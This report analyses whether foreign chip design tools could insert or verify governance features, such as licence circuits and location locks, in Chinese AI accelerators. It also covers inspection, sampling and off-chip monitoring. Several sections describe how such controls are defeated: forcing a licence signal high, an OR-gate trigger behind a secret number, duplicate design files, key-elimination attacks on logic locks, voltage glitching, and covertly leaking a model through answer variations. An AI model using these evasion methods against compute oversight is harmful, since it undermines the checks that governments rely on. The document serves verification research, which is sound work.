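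*Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems* (Knechtel, Kavun and colleagues, 2020) lists features that tools could add at each design step. High-level synthesis could add circuits that identify each chip, synthesis could add locks and security monitors, and place and route could add sensors and random number generators.

They also explain how an ordinary tool can ruin a security function without making a logical error. Suppose a chip hides a secret bit by splitting it into three random-looking bits, so that no single wire carries the secret. The circuit then combines these bits with fresh random ones in a fixed order. A synthesis tool may change the order to save time, because the final answer is the same either way, and the change would pass an equivalence check. But the new order can create a wire that sometimes carries the secret, which an attacker can then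 detect by measuring the chip's power consumption. A vendor that automates security therefore has to protect the added circuits from the later steps of its own tool.

Engineers can add some protection against trojans with existing commercial software. *SALSy* (2023) describes a 65-nanometre chip laid out with Cadence and Siemens tools, in which extra cells fill gaps where a foundry could have inserted a trojan. The protected designs used more power than the unprotected ones.

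### DARPA's programme for automatic security

The DARPA programme that Synopsys joined in 2020, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), is more ambitious. Synopsys's team included Arm, Boeing, UltraSoC and three American universities. Northrop Grumman led the other team, with IBM and two universities. DARPA (2020) wanted to cut the time from a chip's architecture to protected RTL from one year to one week. The protections were meant to counter trojans, reverse engineering, counterfeiting, and attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or timing.

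Designers normally trade off power, size and speed, and AISS adds security as a fourth goal. In *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef*, Leef (2021), who managed the programme, gives the example of a controller for car doors and windows. The designer gives size a weight of 9, power and security 3 each, and speed 2, then weights the four kinds of threat separately. Software searches a huge number of possible designs and presents the best ones. The resulting chip has one part for its ordinary work and another for security, according to DARPA's *AISS*. Leef's examples of security parts include locks, a random-number generator and an "odometer", a circuit that measures how much a chip has been used.

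In an interview in *Advancing IC Design and Test Automation* (Land, 2022), Deirdre Hanford, then Synopsys's chief security officer, said that some AISS chips would not work fully until someone supplied an unlocking key. This is close to a usage licence. She also described an online system that would track chips from manufacture to the end of their lives.

Few results have been published. A postdoctoral researcher's project page, *Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon*, lists a language for specifying security requirements and a proof-of-concept chip design with a PUF, locks and watermarks (hidden marks that identify the owner of a circuit). DARPA seems not to have published evidence that anyone met the one-week target. Synopsys expected to use some of the work commercially. In *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program*, Borza (2020) wrote that the programme was partly preparing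 the security in the company's products five to 15 years later, between 2025 and 2035.

In the last phase, as Synopsys described it, the tool would by itself add "special functionality that we don't want to expose to the designer". The secrecy has an innocent reason, since a protection is harder to defeat if fewer people know how it works. An American defence contractor that trusts Synopsys might welcome it, but a Chinese customer might be alarmed, and would have little reason to accept circuits hidden from its own designers.

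### Activation locks

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, who warned about malicious design tools in 2008, also proposed an activation lock that year to stop foundries from pirating chips. For example, a designer might order 10,000 chips, and the foundry could secretly make 12,000 and sell the extra 2,000 itself.

Their scheme, EPIC, adds gates to some of the wires inside the chip. Each gate takes one bit of a key, and if the bit is wrong, the gate reverses the signal and the chip produces wrong results. When a chip is first switched on, it generates its own pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the unlocking key so that only that chip can decrypt it. The foundry can't activate extra chips without asking the designer, so the designer knows how many working chips exist. Koushanfar and Markov call this active metering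 in *Designing Chips that Protect Themselves*, and argue that design tools must do most of the extra work because engineers have little time for it.

Researchers later found ways to attack many of these locks. In 2015 researchers at Princeton described an attack that needs only the netlist and one working chip. A program finds an input for which different keys would give different outputs, tries it on the working chip and discards every key that would have given the wrong output. Each trial can eliminate a vast number of keys. Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026) judge most earlier protections ineffective because these protections lack a provably secure basis. Earlier locks that used cryptography made the chip considerably more complex, and attackers could remove them or extract their secrets by measuring the chip's power use.

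A more basic problem with using such a lock for governance is that EPIC protects a designer from a dishonest foundry, so it assumes the designer wants the lock to work. A foreign government that wanted to limit a Chinese accelerator would have to protect the lock from the designer, who has the netlist and can identify the lock's gates.

### A usage licence for an accelerator

Suppose the Shanghai company agrees that its accelerator will run at full speed only with a licence renewed every month. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit that could do this, which he calls a security block. It works as follows:

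1. The block starts with an allowance of zero when someone switches the chip on.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to a signing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into the chip and, if it is valid, increases the allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip.

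Each licence works only once, because it matches only the random number it was issued for. A chip running at a billion cycles a second goes through about 2.6 quadrillion cycles in 30 days, so a 52-bit counter could hold a month's allowance. In Petrie's design, the owner needs a new licence after every restart. A milder version could slow the chip rather than stop it when the allowance ran out, by letting through only one data packet in ten.

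Petrie proposes scattering thousands of these blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers 40,000 transistors too few for a block that must also resist attacks that manipulate its voltage or measure its power use. Even if each block were several times larger, ten thousand would take only a few percent of the H100's transistors.

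The table shows how much of this a design tool could supply.

| Part | What a design tool could supply | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key in each chip | A place to store it, or a PUF | The foundry or a test company writes or records a different key for each chip |
| Protected memory | A ready-made block, placed in the layout | The foundry provides memory cells that the owner can't rewrite |
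| Counter and licence check | The whole circuit | The designer decides what it controls |
| Firmware | Sample code | The designer adapts it, and the data centre's operator runs it |
| Signing authority | Nothing | A government, a company or a group of them runs it |
| Resistance to tampering | Sensors, and many scattered copies of the block | The designer closes off alternative paths, and the packaging company adds physical protection |

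A design tool cannot give each chip its own secret key, because a foundry makes every chip of one design from the same set of patterns. Even with a PUF, someone has to read out each chip's number at its first test and store it on a secure server. Leef lists this as a separate step after design.

Petrie's main design avoids this problem because the only key in the chip is a public one, which can be the same in every chip. But a licensing authority cannot tell from a random number which chip produced it. To license a commercial data centre and refuse a military laboratory, the authority would need each chip to identify itself, which requires a secret in the chip.

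The designer's part is also hard to replace. If a program can route its data around the security blocks, the licence has no effect, so Petrie recommends auditing the layout to ensure that every path passes through several of them. The tool can make those connections, but someone who understands the accelerator has to choose them. The authority would also have to sign about 23,000 licences a second to supply a million chips with a thousand blocks each, at two licences per block per day.

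Nobody has built a complete system of this kind for AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for more research on how to protect the components and keep them from disrupting AI training.

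### An optional function

The easiest route is for a vendor to sell the licence circuit as an optional IP block, with a script that places copies around the chip and connects them where the designer indicates. This is ordinary engineering, apart from the security questions that Petrie and Ansari raise.

A designer can remove the circuit before manufacture by switching off the option. Removing it afterwards would be much harder, because an owner would have to alter thousands of places on each chip with a microscope-guided beam, and common beams are too coarse for chips made with the finest manufacturing processes.

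This route raises few new legal problems. American vendors can already sell most tools and IP blocks to Chinese companies that are not on a restricted list. A Chinese government customer might insist on Chinese encryption standards, but a vendor could replace the signature method in Petrie's design with SM2, a Chinese one.

The effect on trust would depend on who could read the circuit and who held the keys. If the vendor supplied readable RTL and the Chinese company signed its own licences, the company would have little to fear. It might even want the function, to stop a foundry from selling extra chips or to rent out computing power by the month. Intel has sold a similar service, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor functions for a fee. An encrypted block with American keys would probably find no buyers in China, so the version that sold there would give no foreign government any control.

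### A condition of the tool licence

A vendor could instead require every AI accelerator designed with its tools to include the circuit. The vendor could set its place-and-route program to output a finished layout only if the circuit is present, and use the contract to bar customers from removing it.

A competent team could still disable it easily. Each block has to produce some signal that means "licence valid", and an engineer with the netlist could write a script that fixes this signal at 1. The blocks would remain in the chip but do nothing. The team could make this change with another company's software after the American tool had finished. A foreign foundry could inspect the layout and reject it, but a Chinese foundry would have no reason to.

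The United States has some legal means to impose such a condition. BIS can attach conditions to export licences, but unlisted Chinese companies don't currently need a licence for everyday design tools, so BIS would first have to restrict those tools again, as it did in May 2025. Since 2020 the United States has also applied its export rules to some foreign-made chips because they were produced using American software. But China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids companies to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese organisations, and it lets those organisations sue. A vendor with offices and customers in both countries could be unable to obey both countries' laws.

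This condition could do more commercial damage than a temporary ban. Chinese customers learn from a ban that their supply is unreliable. They would also learn from this condition that American tools change their chips on behalf of a foreign government, as the most suspicious of them already believe. The condition could lose Synopsys and Cadence much of their Chinese business without limiting many chips.

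### Covert insertion

A tool might also add the circuit secretly. Researchers have shown in small experiments that tools can hide circuits, but finding the right place for one in an unfamiliar accelerator would be difficult.

A real usage licence can't stay secret for long, however. The chip slows or stops unless a new licence arrives, so somebody in the data centre has to pass the requests and licences along. If nobody does, every chip fails within the first month and the designer starts looking for the cause. A covert version would therefore have to let the chip run normally until it received a hidden signal. Such a sabotage device could disable a rival's chips in a crisis, but it couldn't support an agreement, because people can't accept or obey a limit they don't know about.

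The designer would have to find the circuit before removing it. After manufacture, the owner could only try to block the trigger or replace the chips.

A vendor that hid governance features in Chinese chips on its own initiative would probably break American computer-crime law, which exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work. Since 2017, China has forbidden suppliers of network products to install malicious programs, and its courts might well treat a hidden circuit the same way. The vendor's staff in China could face prosecution even if they knew nothing about the circuit.

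Discovery of a secret feature would also undermine efforts to add governance features openly. After one confirmed case, a Chinese designer would have good reason to refuse every security block from an American supplier, including documented ones. A government that hopes to agree on visible limits with China some day should therefore count this risk against using secret ones.

### Whom each route would reach

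Huawei, the most important Chinese maker of AI accelerators, has been unable to buy American design tools since 2019. The United States added three other Chinese AI chip designers to its Entity List, Cambricon in 2022 and Biren and Moore Threads in 2023, so American vendors need a licence to supply them too. A new function in an American tool would not reach any of these companies unless BIS let them buy the tool again.

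That leaves unlisted designers, including smaller start-ups and the chip divisions of some internet companies. They could avoid an unwelcome condition for a while by keeping their current software, since a condition attached to new licence keys would reach them only as their current keys expired. Others could use hacked copies or move the affected step to a Chinese tool. Place and route is the hardest step to move, so a condition enforced there would probably stay effective longest.

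Suppose, for illustration, that listed companies design 60% of China's accelerators and that the designers of half the remaining chips find a way around the condition. The condition would then cover 20% of the chips. These would tend to be the wrong ones, since a company with military customers has more reason to avoid a limit than a company that makes chips for video recommendations.

The optional function would reach only companies that wanted it. Covert insertion could in principle reach any customer that accepts updates, including a military user buying under a false name, as China's National University of Defense Technology did from Cadence. But the vendor or an intelligence agency would have to know who the customer really was to target it, and by then the vendor could stop the sale.

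Delay also weakens all three routes. If the estimate Ansari cites is right, a metering function begun today would be widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034. Chinese layout tools are behind now, but by then they will have had six to eight years to improve, and they will have more customers if American tools carry unwelcome conditions.

### What advocates and critics say about Chinese-designed chips

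Most proposals for on-chip governance start with the companies that lead the market. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours governance in hardware, argues that the main obstacle is adoption by chipmakers, not technical feasibility. It calls for adoption by Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD, and argues that their chips could then be checked wherever they ended up. This would not cover a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese foundry makes.

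Ansari treats China's own chips as a threat to hardware governance as a whole, because it depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. China is spending heavily to change that, and the researchers Ansari cites disagree about how soon it might succeed. Belfield thinks independence is years if not decades away, while Cheung sees Chinese chips approaching the performance of recent Western ones. A model by Yoon and colleagues suggests that very strict export controls can speed up the rival's own development. Compulsory functions in design tools could have the same effect.

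Ansari reviewed proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and sorted them into 20 mechanisms, from power monitoring to off-switches. None of them uses design tools to put governance features into chips. The closest is control over manufacturing supplies, such as lithography machines and silicon wafers.

Critics object to on-chip governance even for American chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a function that inspects a chip's computations would be at best a security weakness required by the government, and at worst a backdoor for watching everything the chip does. If an American critic objects to such a function under the American government's control, a Chinese designer is unlikely to view one that comes with a foreign tool more favorably.

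Some advocates accept part of this objection. Petrie and his co-authors concede, in work that Ansari discusses, that fully automatic checks inside the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as a violation of sovereignty. They suggest that several governments could share control, with a licence valid only if all or most of them approved it. China might accept a system in which it held one of the keys. But if China agreed, Chinese engineers could write the circuit themselves, and a foreign tool would mainly save them time.

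## Could foreign design tools verify governance features in Chinese chips?

Foreign design tools could help check a Chinese chip's design files, but they couldn't show that the chips in a data centre match those files. Somebody would have to examine the chips, and both governments would have to believe the result. The main vendors also lose much of their advantage in this work, because an inspector needs a tool that compares designs correctly, not one that produces the fastest chip. A Chinese or open-source tool might compare designs well enough.

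### Four claims to verify

Suppose that Washington and Beijing agree that the Shanghai company's accelerator will contain a monthly licence circuit. An American inspector would want evidence for four claims:

1. The licence circuit is in the design files.
2. It works as the agreement specifies.
3. Nothing else in the design can bypass it.
4. The chips in use match the design files.

A designer who distrusts a synthesis tool can compare its netlist with the RTL. This comparison is less useful to the inspector, who distrusts the designer, because the designer wrote the RTL. If the RTL contains a bypass, a netlist with the same bypass will match it perfectly.

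A tool can fairly easily establish that the circuit is in the files. It can find the circuit in the RTL, confirm by equivalence checking that it is still in the netlist, and trace its output to see what it controls. The tracing is necessary because a security circuit could be a decoy that controls nothing, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out.

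Engineers could also write rules for how the circuit should behave, such as "the allowance never rises without a valid signature", and use a formal tool to try to prove each one. The circuit is small, so most of these proofs should be practical, but they assume that the chip receives its normal voltage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on the signature check for a chip's firmware, in which the attacker disturbs the voltage at the right moment and the chip accepts a false signature. Engineers have to test real chips to find out whether a licence circuit would resist this attack.

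A bypass is much harder to rule out. A tool can list every path by which data could avoid the licence circuit, but the list will include factory test chains and debugging ports, and an expert has to decide whether each is harmless. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni explain in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that it is extremely hard to prove a design is free of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of in advance. A designer could write the bypass into the specification as an ordinary debugging port. Every later file would then agree with the specification, and the inspector would have no clean version to compare them with.

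No design tool can establish that a chip matches its design files, because a foundry can alter the chip without changing the files. Firmware also needs a separate check, which attestation could provide using a registry of chips' keys compiled during manufacture, as Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* explains. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a manufacturer and a spy agency could together produce valid attestations for a fake device. With a Chinese accelerator, the designer, the foundry and the keeper of the registry might all be under the influence of the government that the inspector is checking.

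| Claim | What a design tool can establish | What the inspector also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is in the files | Nearly all of it | Evidence that the foundry received the same files |
| It works as specified | That its logic obeys the rules | Firmware checks, and tests of real chips at abnormal voltages |
| Nothing bypasses it | A list of possible ways around it | Expert review of the whole design and the firmware |
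| The chips match the files | Only a reference to compare the chips with | Random samples of chips, imaging and on-site inspection |

### How to defeat a location lock

A small change can defeat a control on a chip. Polian and colleagues give the example of an industrial or military system that is allowed to operate only at its buyer's site. One of its circuits checks the GPS coordinates and disables the system if they are wrong. The foundry could find this circuit by reverse engineering and disconnect its output. The circuit would still detect a wrong location, but the system would keep running.

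They consider this attack extremely unlikely because the foundry has nothing to gain, and an illegitimate buyer who wanted to bribe it would probably not know which foundry made the chip. These obstacles largely disappear for a Chinese accelerator under an international agreement. The designer chooses the foundry, both may be in China, and the government that accepted the limit may itself be trying to evade it.

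A designer could also use a hidden circuit to bypass the location check. Suppose the check outputs a 1 in approved places, and the accelerator runs only while it receives that 1. The designer could insert an OR gate, which outputs a 1 if either input is 1, between the check and the rest of the chip. The gate's other input would come from a trigger that permanently outputs a 1 once it detects a secret 64-bit number. The chip would shut down correctly if an inspector tested it in a forbidden place, but it would run anywhere after somebody sent it the number.

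If the gate were in the design files, a formal verification tool would probably find it, because it would break the rule that the accelerator never runs without approval. A careful cheat would therefore keep two sets of files, show the inspector the clean one and send the other to the foundry. To catch this, the inspector would have to see which layout the foundry used or take finished chips apart.

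A location check that times messages has another weakness, because it measures the distance to whatever device holds the chip's secret key. If the designer kept a copy of the key, a small device in Singapore could answer in place of an accelerator in Shenzhen, with no change to the accelerator. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the problems that arise when an inspector can't trust the designer.

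### What an inspection would give away

A thorough search for bypasses requires the complete design, which is among a chip company's most valuable secrets. Parts of the design belong to the foundry and the suppliers of IP blocks, who would also have to agree to show their work to a foreign inspector.

Any weaknesses an inspector found might worry a government even more. An inspector looking for a secret debugging port will also notice careless mistakes, which an intelligence agency could later exploit. The owner usually can't repair a flaw in silicon, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government could therefore have good reason to refuse an inspection even if all its chips complied.

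They think the loss of secrets may be smaller than it first appears, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken many of the leading AI chip designs. That argument doesn't apply to a company that has protected its own. They also suggest technology that would analyse the files without revealing them, for example by reporting only whether the design passed. This would reduce the original problem but not solve it, because the inspector would need some other reason to trust the computer that produced the report.

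### A joint laboratory

Two rival countries could share control of such a computer. Baker and colleagues propose an arrangement for checking AI workloads, which would also work for design files. The inspecting country supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The inspected country controls the room. It blocks radio signals, disconnects outside cables, supervises the operators and checks anything they take out. The only information leaving the room might be a list of rules and whether the design obeyed each one.

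The American side could run Synopsys's or Cadence's software in this room. China would not have to trust the software very much, because a checking tool can't add a circuit to the chip, and it can't send the design to the United States if China's guards do their job.

China would still have to worry about a false accusation, but it could often refute one. A formal tool that finds a bypass can usually produce the inputs that activate it. Chinese engineers could run those inputs through their own simulator and see whether they really bypass the chip's limit.

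A neutral organisation could run the laboratory instead. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) recommend third-party verification authorities, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and hope that such a system could work even between geopolitical rivals. But it is hard to say who would be neutral, because most places with the necessary expertise, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, depend on American technology or protection. The laboratory would also still need tools from some supplier.

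### Each side using its own tools

The two countries could each run their own tools on the same files. They would first calculate a digital fingerprint of the files, so that neither could later claim to have received a different version. The United States might use Cadence's equivalence checker, and China might use a domestic one. Neither side would have to trust the other's software, and a bypass would go undetected only if both tools missed it.

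They could also exchange proofs. Many solvers in formal verification tools can record each step of a proof, and a much simpler program can check those steps. An engineer could then accept a proof from Cadence's software without trusting the software. Proofs about a whole accelerator might be too large to handle, so this method is better suited to the licence circuit.

This remedy requires a lot of disclosure, especially from the foundry. An American tool needs the foundry's process design kit to extract a netlist from a layout. A Chinese foundry such as SMIC would have to share that kit, and an American vendor would probably need a US licence to work with SMIC, which is on the Entity List.

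An inspector could also repeat the synthesis and layout steps to see whether they produced the same result. Baker and colleagues mention this option but caution that design tools may give slightly different results each time, and that running them on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

Repeating the steps would also miss a circuit that the design tool itself had added, since the same tool would probably add it again. An American inspector who trusts Synopsys could run Design Compiler again to show that a Chinese company had not edited the first result, but a Chinese engineer who suspects Synopsys would learn almost nothing from the second run.

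### Open-source tools and designs

Open-source tools seem neutral because engineers on both sides can read the code. In 2022 Kleinhans thought they were mainly useful for chips made with older manufacturing processes. This limits inspectors less than designers. A designer using an open-source tool may end up with a slow 7-nanometre accelerator, but an inspector only needs the tool to read an existing design, and can wait a few extra days for the result.

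Open code can still contain mistakes, and researchers have found some by testing open-source design tools. A compromised compiler can also add a backdoor that isn't in the source code, as the tampered copies of Xcode did, so each country would have to build the tool with its own compiler. Both copies would still contain any mistake in the shared code, whereas two tools written separately probably wouldn't have the same mistake.

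Chinese officials might not regard the tools as neutral. According to Kleinhans, DARPA has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in open-source design software.

The two countries could also agree on an open design for the licence circuit, possibly starting from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that somebody could introduce a subtle weakness while designing an open circuit, and that reviewers might miss it. They want an international review in which the designers justify every choice. This would help show that the circuit works, but it would not reveal a bypass elsewhere in the accelerator, because the rest of the design would probably stay secret.

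### Random samples of chips

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip to detect large-scale cheating. If 1% of a country's accelerators differ from the agreed design, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes no altered ones is 0.99ⁿ. For 299 chips this is just under 5%, so the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The total number of chips hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample.

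Close inspection destroys a chip, so the table also gives the value of the samples at $30,000 each.

| Share of chips altered | Samples for a 95% chance of including one | Value of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $900 million |

If a country with a million accelerators altered 1% of them, it would have 10,000 altered chips, enough for a substantial secret data centre. Sampling is therefore good at catching cheating on that scale, but poor at catching a few dozen altered chips.

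The figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half, they would need 598 samples in the 1% case. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online discussion, considers testing the inspectors by giving them some deliberately altered chips.

Imaging would take far longer than collecting the samples. At the speed of the published 28-nanometre experiments, one microscope would need two and a half years per accelerator, or roughly 750 years for all 299. If inspectors photographed only the 1% of each chip around the licence circuit, 30 microscopes could finish in three months, but a bypass could be hidden in the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work further by imaging different layers on separate copies of a chip and using microscopes with many beams. They say the next step, determining whether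 a scanned layout matches the code that describes the design, still needs research.

The inspectors themselves also have to choose the chips, from a complete list. Otherwise a government could keep the altered ones in a building that the inspectors don't know about. Sampling at the factory avoids much of this problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices and a chance of over 99.9% for a batch of 10,000. They would also station representatives of each bloc in the factories and distribute devices to customers at random, so that a cheat could not steer altered ones to a chosen buyer.

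### Hardware that rivals could both trust

Several recent proposals put the checks in a separate device, which can be much simpler than the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor would handle all data going in and out, and could report on the accelerator's work or enforce agreed rules.

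Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to obtain a guarantee processor that rivals would accept. The rivals could examine an existing design together, create a new one together, or each make their own. If each bloc made its own, every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. Each side could then rely on its own chip, made with its own tools in its own foundry. In Aarne and Petrie's hypothetical example, this raises the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost.

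The two processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, to protect the part that compares their outputs. Both governments could also find this arrangement unacceptable, because either bloc could build its processor to give a wrong answer on command and so lock the other bloc's accelerators. Chinese officials already say they fear this kind of remote shutdown.

A separate processor should be easier to inspect. If its designers used a 28-nanometre process, open-source tools could do more of the work, and the published imaging methods already work on chips of that generation. But the processor would have to keep up with the accelerator's traffic. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this would slow the accelerator, and regards the processor as a single point of failure.

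Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. They estimate that chip companies would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older accelerators would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. The estimate relies mostly on Nvidia's product cycles, so it may not apply to Chinese designers. Adding a device to existing accelerators, for instance by replacing the network card, would be quicker, but an attacker could more easily separate the device from the accelerator.

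They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which always looked ambitious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, listed it among the approaches that needed an early start because most of them required years of research. Baker and colleagues found that funders had granted $4.1 million for this kind of hardware in 2024, and expected to add $2–10 million for a wider range of hardware mechanisms in 2025, a total that would buy fewer than 500 H100s.

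One security specialist told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the protections of every dedicated security module they had got hold of. Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique protects a chip well enough from design through to manufacture. Even a sound system might fail for political reasons. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that monitoring could become useless if governments merely thought it likely that somebody had subverted it. As a last resort, governments might switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the economic benefits of running them.

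### Checks outside the chip

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design meant to avoid these problems. Monitoring devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would calculate fingerprints of all the data that passed through, and an inspector could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. Optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the signals, so that it could check the other side's equipment. The two sides would generate any necessary random numbers together. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

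This system doesn't require any particular feature in the chip, so it would work for a Huawei accelerator as well as for one designed with Synopsys's tools. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, another paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that also avoids new chip designs and deep inspection of silicon.

But the monitoring devices would detect a secret computation only when its results left the building, so inspectors would also have to ensure that the data had no other way out. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a very large data centre could hide 40 megabits a second in small variations in its AI models' answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They suggest ways to reduce this leakage, but nobody has yet tested the complete system.

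### Whose tools would each side have to trust?

| Remedy | What the United States would have to trust | What China would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory with American tools | The American vendors | Its own control of the room |
| Each side using its own tools | Its own tools | Its own tools |
| Open-source tools | The shared code and its own compiler | The shared code and its own compiler |
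| Random samples of chips | The software that compares images with the layout | The same software, and the inspectors' discretion |
| A guarantee processor from each bloc | The tools behind its own processor, and the shared enclosure | The tools behind its own processor, and the shared enclosure |
| Monitoring outside the chip | No chip design tools for the accelerator | No chip design tools for the accelerator |

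Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens could therefore be useful as inspectors for the American side, but not as neutral judges. If Synopsys reported no problems in a set of Chinese design files, that might satisfy Washington. Beijing would have little reason to accept the report as proof that the chip contained no hidden American circuit, and neither government could use it to prove what a foundry had made.

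If the United States and China wanted to verify a governance feature inside Chinese chips, the most credible method would probably be for each to run its own checker in a joint laboratory and then take samples at the factory. The American side would most likely use a tool from one of the main vendors, but it could use any competent checker it trusted. The United States would therefore not need Chinese designers to keep using American software to inspect their chips.
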